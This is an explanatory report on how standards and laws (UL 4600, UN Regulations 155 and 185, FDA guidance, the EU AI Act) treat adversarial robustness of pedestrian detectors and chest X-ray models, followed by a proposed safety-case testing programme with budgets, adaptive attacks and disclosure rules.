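The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists many topics that the safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address, including machine learning, but sets no pass mark for the vehicle. An assessor independent of the developers then judges the argument made in the safety case. The developers could support a claim of robustness with an adaptive attack by specialists, a run of AutoAttack or a good test score, and the assessor would have to know why these differ. Independence alone may not be enough, since independent reviewers at leading conferences had accepted the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues later broke.

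### Cybersecurity rules for cars

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) sets out how a manufacturer should handle attackers. Engineers list what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. They can base feasibility on how much time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the car an attacker would need. These factors cover the human effort that Apruzzese and colleagues found missing from research papers.

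The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk. The standard recommends testing for weaknesses that the analysis missed, and mentions penetration testing, in which a hired tester tries to break in. Penetration testers adapt to what they find, much as designers of adaptive attacks do. But they usually look for ways into software, and even a skilled tester may never have used gradients to attack a perception model such as a pedestrian detector.

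UN Regulation 155 makes a similar process compulsory in countries that apply it. In the EU it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must have a system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test the protections sufficiently. An approval authority checks both the system and the vehicle. The regulation's list of threats includes false messages and tampered software updates but does not name adversarial examples. An authority could still ask about them, because manufacturers must also assess any relevant threats that are not on the list.

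The regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor for new attacks and report to the authority at least once a year, so protection must adapt as threats change. However, this does not require manufacturers to tailor test attacks to their own cars. A manufacturer could learn of a new sticker attack, try the published pattern on its cars, find that it fails and close the matter without knowing whether an attack designed for those cars would work.

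### The UN rules for fully automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. According to AFP, in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, governments voted separately to add identical rules to a 1958 agreement and a 1998 agreement. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer can sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further controls. The 1998 agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. Neither version of the rules covers driver assistance, so neither would apply to the four commercial cars in the stop-sign tests.

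The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as covering passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light four-wheelers. Reports differ on when it takes effect. A UN official told AFP that he expected January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month from June. Countries in the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object to a new regulation, so January is more likely.

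WAM reports that the regulation requires vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, a documented process for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. They must also show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, keep monitoring it after sale, and store safety-relevant data from each vehicle.

The proposal for the 1998 agreement combines simulation, track tests and road tests with a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A Japanese official explains in a GlobalAutoRegs report of a March meeting that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also describes a draft without a single performance threshold.

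This approach makes sense because serious crashes are too rare for test driving alone to prove a vehicle's safety, and a fixed set of track tests would encourage manufacturers to prepare for those tests. But it leaves the rules without a clear standard for how hard manufacturers must look for failures. Draft guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs covers critical situations and how to show that a simulation is credible, but it only explains existing requirements.

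The comparison with a human driver also mainly tests average performance, so a fleet could pass despite a serious weakness that no attacker has used yet. The duty to show that there is no unreasonable risk could still cover such a weakness if someone looks for it.

### American and British vehicle law

The United States voted for the UN rules, so the 1998 agreement requires it to start its own process for adopting them into American law. It can still decide against them at the end of that process.

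In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and don't need government approval before selling them. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if it finds a defect. The standards contain no general test for an automated vehicle's perception. In 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise several standards that assume a human driver, but these concern equipment such as windscreen wipers and gear displays. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.

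One federal standard, number 127, tests perception systems indirectly. As NHTSA issued it in 2024, it requires automatic emergency braking on new cars from September 2029, including for pedestrians in the dark. Testers use a specified dummy in specified situations. This gives every manufacturer the same clear target, and the standard will probably save lives. But like the IIHS rating, the test does not search for clothing or lighting that makes a particular car fail.

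Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, requires government authorisation before a vehicle may legally drive itself. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not specify a test method, so any duty to search for worst cases would have to come from those principles or later regulations. The government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

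### How the FDA treats scan readers

A company that wants to sell a scan-reading model in the US usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For most such devices, the company has to show that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. This sets a low bar for adversarial robustness if nobody tested the older product against attacks.

The FDA's main document on AI devices is still the draft it published in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes it as 67 pages of advice on managing a device from design to use, with examples of what to submit. The draft's cybersecurity section lists model evasion (the use of adversarial examples) as a threat to AI. It suggests security tests, including malformed inputs and penetration testing, but doesn't define an adaptive attack or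 set a minimum robust accuracy. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance the agency will publish if it has the resources.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance. A company can use such a plan to get clearance for future changes together with the original device. The plan describes the changes, how the company will test each one and what risks they bring. The company can then retrain its model within the plan without a new submission.

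Adaptive attacks are hard to include in such a plan because the company has to set its tests before the updated model exists. If the plan lists five attacks, developers can make each update resist those five without anyone knowing how it handles others. The company could avoid this by specifying a procedure instead, such as giving attackers full access to each new version and a stated amount of time and computing power. The guidance allows this but doesn't require it.

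The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that "guidance documents do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A company may therefore ignore guidance if it can satisfy the law another way. But companies have a strong reason to follow guidance, because a reviewer can ask for missing evidence and delay clearance until the company provides it.

The law itself is firmer on cybersecurity. Since 2023, companies whose devices contain software and can connect to the internet have had to plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide a list of its software components. The FDA's separate cybersecurity guidance recommends penetration testing and a report on the testers' independence and skill. Those details are useful because a hospital can't learn much from a failed attack without knowing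 who carried it out. But a penetration test that finds no way into the software would not show how the model handles adversarial examples.

### The EU Medical Device Regulation

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software must perform reliably for its intended use, and developers must follow the state of the art in risk management, information security, verification and validation. The regulation contains no reference to adversarial examples and no method for testing robustness. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally in a class that needs a notified body's approval.

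A notified body could use these general duties to ask how a model performs on scans from a new machine, or whether someone could alter a scan on its way to the model. Whether it asks depends on its expertise. A manufacturer could answer the second question with digital signatures, as Levy and colleagues recommend, instead of claiming that the model resists altered scans.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

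The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. It also distinguishes accidents from attacks, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's unofficial copy of the amended Act.

Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, and suggests backup systems as one option. Rain on a sensor or an unfamiliar scanner would plausibly count, but the article doesn't mention searching for such conditions.

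The Act requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", developers must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

This wording leaves two gaps. First, a measure against adversarial examples could be a signature on the scan or a log that helps detect tampering, rather than a more robust model. Second, the phrase "unauthorised third parties" is a poor fit for the dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' fraud scenario, because a doctor is an authorised user of the system. Article 9 of the Act may cover the dermatologist instead, since it requires developers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

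Article 9 also requires tests before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer has set beforehand. A developer could still use an adaptive attack by fixing the perturbation set, the attacker's budget and the lowest acceptable robust accuracy in advance, then choosing the attack once the model is finished. But the article doesn't clearly forbid a developer from setting thresholds only for ordinary accuracy and accuracy under random noise.

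The Act arguably still requires adaptive attacks in some cases, because Article 8 requires developers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and researchers have treated adaptive attacks as the proper test of a defence since at least 2019. However, the measures only have to suit the risks, and a manufacturer can point out that there are few confirmed attacks. The case for a duty seems strongest when the manufacturer relies on the model's own resistance to attack, since an adaptive attack is the best way to check that claim. It seems weaker when the protection is a signature, which a tester can check directly.

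European standards bodies could settle the question through the official standards for the Act. A developer that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. But the standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for amending the Act. If a standard listed a few fixed attacks, developers would have a reason to tune their models against those attacks, and a model could be presumed compliant without being robust.

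The Act also requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested. A hospital could use these levels to compare two scan-reading models, but the comparison would mean little unless both developers tested with similarly strong attacks.

For medical devices, the notified body checks these requirements as part of its device assessment. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it can demand more or run its own under Annex VII of the Act. However, it gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if necessary and after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. A white-box attack needs that access from the start, so most notified bodies will probably have to judge attacks that the developer ran or paid for.

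### Why the Act treats scanners and cars differently

A medical AI system is high-risk under the Act if it needs a notified body's approval and is either a device itself or a safety component of one. Software sold separately to read scans is itself a device, so it normally qualifies. The status of a network that reconstructs images inside an MRI scanner is less clear, because its purpose is to make scans faster or clearer. The 2026 amendments exclude components that serve only performance or convenience, but not those whose failure would endanger health. A reconstruction network that can erase a lesion from an image would probably count as a safety component.

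Cars are listed in a different part of the same annex, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, do not apply to them directly. Instead, articles that amend the EU's vehicle laws require the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. The European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that these laws will, "in due course", include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Until then, a car maker has no direct duty under the Act to deal with adversarial examples.

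Makers of software that reads medical scans will have to comply with a law that explicitly mentions adversarial inputs, while no vehicle rule does so yet. The difference is limited, though, because cars still need approval under Regulation 155 and the EU already has detailed rules for automated vehicles. An assessment under either could consider adversarial stickers.

Under the amended AI Act, high-risk systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This will probably not help either industry much. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not apply where sector rules already cover the product, as they do for medical devices and motor vehicles.

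### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Cooley, a law firm, reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. For AI in medical devices, it moved the start of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For other high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, the requirements start on 2 December 2027. The articles that require the Commission to consider these requirements in new vehicle rules have applied since 27 July 2026.

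According to Osborne Clarke's copy, the Act applies to devices already on the market before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hospital could therefore buy a scan reader in July 2028 and use it for years without anyone having checked it against Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include those sold to some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

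After the Act applies, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes the developer planned in the original assessment generally don't count as substantial, a rule similar to the FDA's change plans. A certificate can last up to five years, long enough for 60 monthly updates. If the developer attacks only the first version, the result may be weak evidence about the last one.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some requirements for medical devices where the device rules already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Article 15 is among the provisions it could limit, but dropping the part on adversarial examples would be hard to justify because the Medical Device Regulation requires information security only in general terms.

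MedTech Europe, a trade association for the device industry, had asked for the AI requirements to apply to medical devices through the medical device rules alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The deal exempted industrial AI and moved machinery to the part of the annex that contains cars, but left medical devices where they were.

That may change. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, points to a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices. The EU had not adopted it when the Omnibus passed. If it does, the duty to deal with adversarial examples could reach AI that reads scans the same way it is meant to reach cars, but only if the Commission writes that duty into the device rules.

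## What should an assurance programme contain?

Regulators mostly leave the choice of tests to the manufacturer, who then has to explain why the results show that a product is safe enough to use. Safety engineers set out this explanation in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Some standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

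### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case for a car with a pedestrian detector might start from the claim that, on lit town roads at up to 30 mph, the car brakes in time for any pedestrian it could physically avoid. Engineers split this claim into smaller ones: the detector finds the pedestrian early enough, the tracker doesn't lose them, and the brakes respond. They keep splitting until evidence, such as a test result, can support each claim directly. They also write down their assumptions, because the argument fails if one of them is false.

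AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this structure to learned models. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the model.
2. Turn these into requirements that developers can measure, such as a maximum miss rate.
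3. Collect suitable data for training and testing.
4. Train the model and record the choices made.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have never seen.
6. Install the model in the full system, test it there and monitor it in use.

Each stage adds its own argument to the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK handles only simple country roads, but its safety case needed 34 items of evidence and argument.

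A safety case for a hospital model can build on existing paperwork. Britain's National Health Service already uses safety cases and hazard logs (*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, 2025). Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) consulted medical manufacturers for their *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). They found AMLAS useful but recommended extra guidance for healthcare. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* now provides some of that guidance.

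How much a worst-case finding matters depends on the claim being tested. If a manufacturer claims that no pattern printed on a T-shirt can hide a pedestrian from its detector, one T-shirt that does so refutes the claim. The same T-shirt is hardly evidence against a claim that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary traffic. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because developers would have to show that no attack works. Without a mathematical proof, the best evidence developers can offer is a record of serious attacks that failed.

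The table separates established practice from proposed additions supported by the evidence on attacks and stress tests. AMLAS leaves the choice of test method open.

| Step | Established practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Name the hazard | Trace possible harm back to the model's output | Define a system-level failure before searching |
| Set the limits | State the operating domain and, in security work, a threat model | Plan natural and malicious perturbation sets together |
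| Freeze the product | Record the software version | Include every filter, threshold and monitor |
| Appoint testers | Keep testing independent of development | Give testers white-box access and a fixed budget |
| Search | Test on unseen data | Add adaptive and likelihood-guided searches |
| Replay | Test the model in the whole system | Replay the failures that the searches found |
| Judge severity | Rate each hazard | Ask drivers or clinicians to rate each kind of failure |
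| Repair and retest | Fix the fault and test again | Run a fresh adaptive search |
| Monitor | Audit results and repeat tests after updates | Start new searches from reported incidents |

### Name the hazard

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. If it misses a pedestrian, someone may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes when nothing is in the way, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The manufacturer would have to rate the first hazard again for a driverless taxi, because nobody could brake if SMIRK missed a pedestrian.

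The manufacturer also has to decide what counts as a failure. At 30 mph, a car needs about 15 metres to stop under hard braking. If the software and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 7 metres before it starts to brake. Testers could therefore count a failure whenever the car has no stable track of a pedestrian standing in the road 22 metres ahead. A detector that loses the pedestrian intermittently at 60 metres but tracks them steadily from 40 metres onwards would pass.

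If the chest X-ray model only sorts the radiologist's queue, the only hazard is delay. But WYAAT's *Annalise AI training documents*, written for a group of Yorkshire hospital trusts, describe a tool that labels chest X-rays within a minute and sends the labelled images to the archive, where any authorised member of staff can see them immediately. The aim is to speed up front-line decisions. An emergency doctor might act on a wrong label before a radiologist has read the scan, so the hazards should include wrong treatment as well as delay.

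### Set the threat model and perturbation sets

The threat model should cover more than altered inputs. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, sort attacks by whether they target the data, the training or the model in use. For example, someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model fail only when a chosen trigger appears. A search over rain and small pixel changes would probably never produce that trigger, so the manufacturer has to protect its training data separately.

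For the two example products, the plan might set these limits:

| | Pedestrian detector | Chest X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Rain up to 40 mm per hour, low sun, dirt on the lens, reflective clothing | Portable machines, exposure, the patient's position, tubes and wires |
| Malicious changes | Printed patterns on clothing, posters on the road | Pixel changes of up to 1% of the range, added or erased lesions |
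| Left to other protections | A covered camera, which the car can detect | A swapped scan, which an identity check can catch |

Testers should stay within these limits when they judge the manufacturer's claims. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't break a defence that was never claimed to stop it, although the finding may still be important. A manufacturer could exploit this by choosing very narrow limits, so the independent testers should review the limits before the search starts.

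### Freeze the model and its defences

SMIRK shows why testers need the finished product. Its developers added a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike those in the training data. On the verification images, the cage cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But it rejected real pedestrians too, and the share of images within 50 metres in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian rose from 0.18% to 3.2%.

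SMIRK still met its requirement, which allowed misses in up to 7% of images, but it is worrying that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses at all distances involved simulated men. The miss rate for men rose from about 0.1% to 3.8%, while the rate for women stayed at about 0.1%. A tester who attacked only the original detector, or checked only the overall rate, would not have known that the safety cage made the system worse at detecting men.

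The version frozen for testing should include the model's weights, any image filters, the confidence thresholds, the tracker and all runtime monitors. If the developers change any of these during the search, earlier results no longer apply to the product. They can still fix a dangerous fault immediately, but they then need to freeze the new version and restart the affected tests.

### Give testers access and a budget

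Hawkins and colleagues require verification to be independent of development, with greater independence for more critical models. This can mean separate teams or organisations, or test scans from a different hospital. Tramèr's group broke thirteen image defences, which is a good reason to apply the same rule to attacks.

Outside testers also need the developers' help, because someone new to a car's software could spend weeks just getting it to run. The developers should provide a working copy, access to gradients and answers to questions, but they shouldn't choose the attacks. The contract should entitle testers to payment for their time, whatever they find.

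The manufacturer may want to keep parts of the design secret from the testers. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The key that signs hospital scans meets both conditions if the hospital protects it properly. A network's design fails the first condition because the manufacturer can't easily replace it after a leak.

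The budget should list specialist hours, computing time, queries and physical trials separately. Lidar stress tests took 90 minutes per scene in the study by Delecki and colleagues. At that rate, 500 scenes would occupy one computer for about 31 days. Using 31 computers would cut this to about a day, but the programme would still need a specialist who understands the defence.

### Run the searches in order of cost

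Standard tests should come first because they take few resources and show which inputs the model already gets wrong. Borg and colleagues defined 2,430 combinations of pedestrian type, starting position, distance, speed, walking direction and car speed, then chose 25 that together cover every pair of settings. SMIRK started braking as soon as it could in all 25, but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead.

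Covering every pair is efficient, but the 25 scenarios are only 1% of the combinations. If SMIRK failed only for a child running diagonally towards a fast car, this set could easily miss the failure. Borg and colleagues excluded attacks and didn't use guided searches, but they suggest guided searches would be a useful complement.

The adaptive attacks come next. For the pedestrian detector, testers would optimise a clothing pattern against the detector and tracker together, concentrating on the distances at which the car must decide to brake. For the X-ray model, they would search for small pixel changes that lower the score of an urgent scan and evade any detector of altered files. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can run before the specialists start, so they don't spend time on weaknesses a program can find.

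The likelihood-guided search for natural failures comes last. It needs measured frequencies, such as how often heavy rain occurs at night or how often a portable machine underexposes a scan. Without them, the search can still find failures for engineers to fix, but importance sampling can't give a trustworthy failure rate.

### Decide in advance when to stop

The plan should set a minimum search budget and a condition for extending it. For example, it could require the search to continue if the last doubling of the budget produced a new kind of failure. Finding a failure is a poor reason to stop, because the next one may have a different cause. Testers could stop early, however, if they find a fault so serious that the product needs a redesign. Stopping when the results look good is worse than stopping at a failure, because the manufacturer could end each search just before it finds one.

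Two independent teams can help to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Borg and colleagues used this idea, called capture–recapture, when several reviewers inspected their documents. If one team finds a kinds of failure, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ a · b / c.

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 kinds of failure, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, and the teams have found 16 different kinds, so about four remain. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every kind is equally easy to find. If both use the same attack software, they will find the same easy failures and the estimate will be too low. The method is therefore better for showing that a search should continue than for proving that it is complete.

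### Report a search that finds nothing

A report of "no failures found" is useful only if readers can tell how hard the testers tried. They should plot failures against budget and run the same attack on a model that they know to be weak. Suppose testers attack three pedestrian detectors on the same 500 scenes, with these results:

| Computing time | Failures, known-weak model | Failures, detector A | Failures, detector B |
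|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 430 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 hours | 488 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 hours | 500 | 0 | 7 |
| 80 hours | 500 | 0 | 19 |

After ten hours, detectors A and B look equally robust. By 80 hours, B has failed in 19 scenes and the number is still rising, so its true number of failures is probably higher. The result for A is more convincing because the same attack defeated the weak model. If the scenes are a random sample, the 3/n rule suggests that this attack, with this budget, would succeed against A in at most 0.6% of similar scenes, but a better attack might succeed in far more.

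The known-weak model needs the same kind of defence as the product. If the product rounds its pixel values, breaking a model without rounding shows only that the attack code runs. An independent party could also plant ten weaknesses in copies of the product without telling the testers where they are. If the testers find all ten, they would probably find at least 74% of similar weaknesses, since a team with a lower detection rate would find all ten less than 5% of the time. This doesn't show how well they would find kinds of weakness that were not planted.

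The report should also include the testers' names, experience and access, who paid them, and every attack they tried. The safety case can then include the claim that a named team with a stated budget found no successful attack within the stated limits, which is more accurate than calling the model "robust".

### Replay failures in the whole system

Next, testers replay each failure in the complete car or clinical process. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that runs attacks first in simulation, then with real hardware, and finally with real vehicles. It can also record each time a human driver takes over. The paper gives no test results for the platform, but the sequence makes sense because testers can use simulation to discard harmless failures before track tests.

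For the pedestrian detector, testers would check whether the car stops, how fast it hits the dummy if it doesn't, and whether a driver could have intervened. Ordinary drivers are better suited to that last check than professional test drivers, who expect the car to fail. For the X-ray model, testers can replay a day's worklist with the altered scores and measure how long each urgent patient would have waited. Hospitals can also run a new model in the background while staff keep using the existing process. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment.

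Clinicians should then rate how serious each failure is, without knowing which search found it. Missing an old scar may change nothing, but a patient who waits four hours with a missed collapsed lung may die. The ratings should reflect how staff actually use the model. If the emergency department treats an unmarked X-ray as normal, the radiologist's later reading protects patients less than it would under the official process.

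### Weigh natural failures by frequency, but not attacks

Suppose the X-ray model reads 50,000 scans, of which 1%, or 500, show an urgent condition. It normally misses 5% of these, or 25. Now suppose an imaging artefact appears in 2% of scans and raises the miss rate to 20%. If the condition is equally common with and without the artefact, the expected number of misses is

490 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.20 = 24.5 + 2 = 26.5.

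Total misses therefore rise by only 1.5, although patients whose scans have the artefact are four times as likely to have their condition missed. An ordinary audit would not detect this rise, because the total typically varies by about five through chance alone. The manufacturer should report both the rise in total misses and the 20% miss rate for scans with the artefact. It can use the rise to help decide which fault to fix first, and hospitals can use the miss rate to see that these scans need extra care.

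Waiting for enough natural cases takes too long. Only one scan in 5,000 has both the artefact and the condition, so collecting 200 such scans takes a million scans. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Enabling safe and rapid AI deployment at scale* reports that one English hospital trust takes over 135,000 chest X-rays a year, so the trust would need about seven years to reach a million. A tester can instead take 200 positive scans from the archive and add the artefact with software. At a miss rate of 20%, the model would miss about 40 of these scans, compared with 10 at a miss rate of 5%, and that difference is easy to detect. The tester still needs a few real examples to check that the simulated artefact has the same effect as the real one.

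This calculation does not hold if someone can add the artefact deliberately, because they choose which scans have it and the 2% frequency no longer applies. An insider could add it to all 500 urgent scans, which would raise the expected number of misses from 25 to 100. An attacker who wants to harm one patient needs to alter only that patient's scan. With access to the model, they could keep adjusting the change until the model misses the scan, so the risk of a miss for that patient could approach 100%.

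Past frequency is also a poor guide to future attacks, since it gives zero weight to any attack that hasn't happened yet. The manufacturer should therefore list malicious failures separately in the safety case and record, for each one, how reliably the attack works, what access and effort it takes, and how many patients or cars one attacker could reach. The manufacturer can still decide that an attack is too unlikely to justify a repair, but it should present this as a judgement about attackers, not as a measured rate.

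Likewise, a car manufacturer can weigh a failure in heavy rain by the share of driving done in heavy rain, but it can't weigh a failure caused by a road poster this way.

### Repair, then search again

Retraining is only one way to repair a failure. If a road poster causes false braking, the car could brake only when radar confirms an obstacle, provided this doesn't make it miss real pedestrians. If the model misses findings on portable X-rays, the hospital could send all of them to a radiologist until a better model is ready. Digital signatures are a better defence against altered files than retraining.

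After a repair, testers should replay the old failures to confirm that they are gone. A pass is weak evidence of general improvement, because the developers may have trained the model on those exact cases. Hawkins and colleagues keep verification data away from developers to stop them from working around particular samples. For the same reason, testers should run a fresh search for attacks on new scenes or scans, using the repaired model's gradients.

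Repeated attempts can also make a weak model look good. A model that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. If a developer tries 20 such versions on the same test set, and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes by luck. The safety case should state how many versions the developers tested, and they should test the final version on data not used for any earlier version.

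### Disclose what users need to know

Publishing a natural failure carries little risk because publication doesn't make the conditions that cause it more likely. Users may also be able to avoid the problem immediately, for example by driving manually in heavy rain or reading portable X-rays first. Publishing a working attack is riskier because anyone could copy a poster design before the manufacturer has updated its cars.

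It seems sensible for testers to report a successful attack to the manufacturer and regulator first and agree on a publication date with them. Other companies that use the same model should also be warned. The public report can describe the threat model, the budget and the result, but leave out the pattern and the code until most users have the repair. The researchers who fooled one of four commercial cars with stop-sign stickers similarly withheld the names of the affected models.

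The manufacturer should not have sole control over the publication date, because it might delay publication indefinitely. If it can't repair a fault in time, drivers and hospitals still need to know enough to protect themselves. The independent assessor should see the full results from the start, including failed repairs.

### Monitor and repeat after updates

Even a thorough search covers only the conditions its planners considered. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends that hospitals audit a model's answers against pathology results or patient outcomes where possible. Hospitals should also track how often radiologists disagree with the model and compare its results across scanners. Since October 2024, UK rules have required providers to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays and other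 scans using ionising radiation, with the version in use and the year of installation for each entry.

This list matters for worst-case testing because a result applies only to the version that testers attacked. The College also warns that new scanners and image-processing software can change a model's performance unexpectedly. A hospital may therefore need to search again for natural failures even when the model hasn't changed.

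A car manufacturer can collect hard braking events, driver takeovers and cases where the camera and radar disagree. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a framework that estimates a model's performance separately for each situation and shows where there is still little evidence. That could help testers decide where to search next. If the fleet has driven thousands of hours in daylight but only a few in fog, more daylight driving adds little new information. But normal operation is much less informative about attacks, because an attacker may do nothing for years and then attack repeatedly.

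Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A full adaptive search by specialists may be too expensive for a small monthly change, so a manufacturer could run the standard tests and automated attacks every time. It would bring in specialists after a change to the network, its training data or its defences, and at least once a year, because attacks improve even if the product stays the same.

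### How cars and hospitals differ

| | Pedestrian detector | Chest X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to inputs | Anyone can place objects on the street | Insiders and intruders can edit the file exactly |
| Time to react | Usually seconds | Often minutes or hours |
| Human review | A driver at most | Usually a radiologist, sometimes after others have acted |
| Update cycle | The manufacturer can often update the whole fleet remotely | Hospitals may run different versions on different scanners |

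An assurance programme should spend the most on the attacks that an attacker has the access to carry out. The car programme should spend more on physical trials, because a digital pattern that fails when printed poses little threat on the street. The hospital programme can run most of its attacks on image files, but it also needs a penetration test to find out who could replace those files.

How testers count failures depends on the time available to react. Missing an object in a single frame may not matter when driving, but a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres during a one-second miss, which leaves less room to brake. Testing driving models therefore requires video and a closed-loop simulator. Single scans are often enough for testing medical imaging models, provided testers also measure how long each error delays treatment.

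Human review offers more protection in hospitals than on the road, but testers should measure that protection instead of assuming it. They can give radiologists realistic worklists that include wrong model outputs and count how many of those errors the radiologists correct. For driver assistance, they can measure how often drivers intervene in time. A driverless car has no driver to intervene, so testers need stronger evidence that its perception model and backup systems work.

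Remote updates let a car manufacturer fix a fault quickly, but they can also spread a new one to every car overnight. The manufacturer should finish running automated attacks on an update before release, then send it to a small part of the fleet first. Hospitals may keep using an old version long after the manufacturer has fixed its faults in a newer one. The manufacturer of a medical system must therefore record which versions each hospital uses, and either keep testing the older ones or withdraw them.
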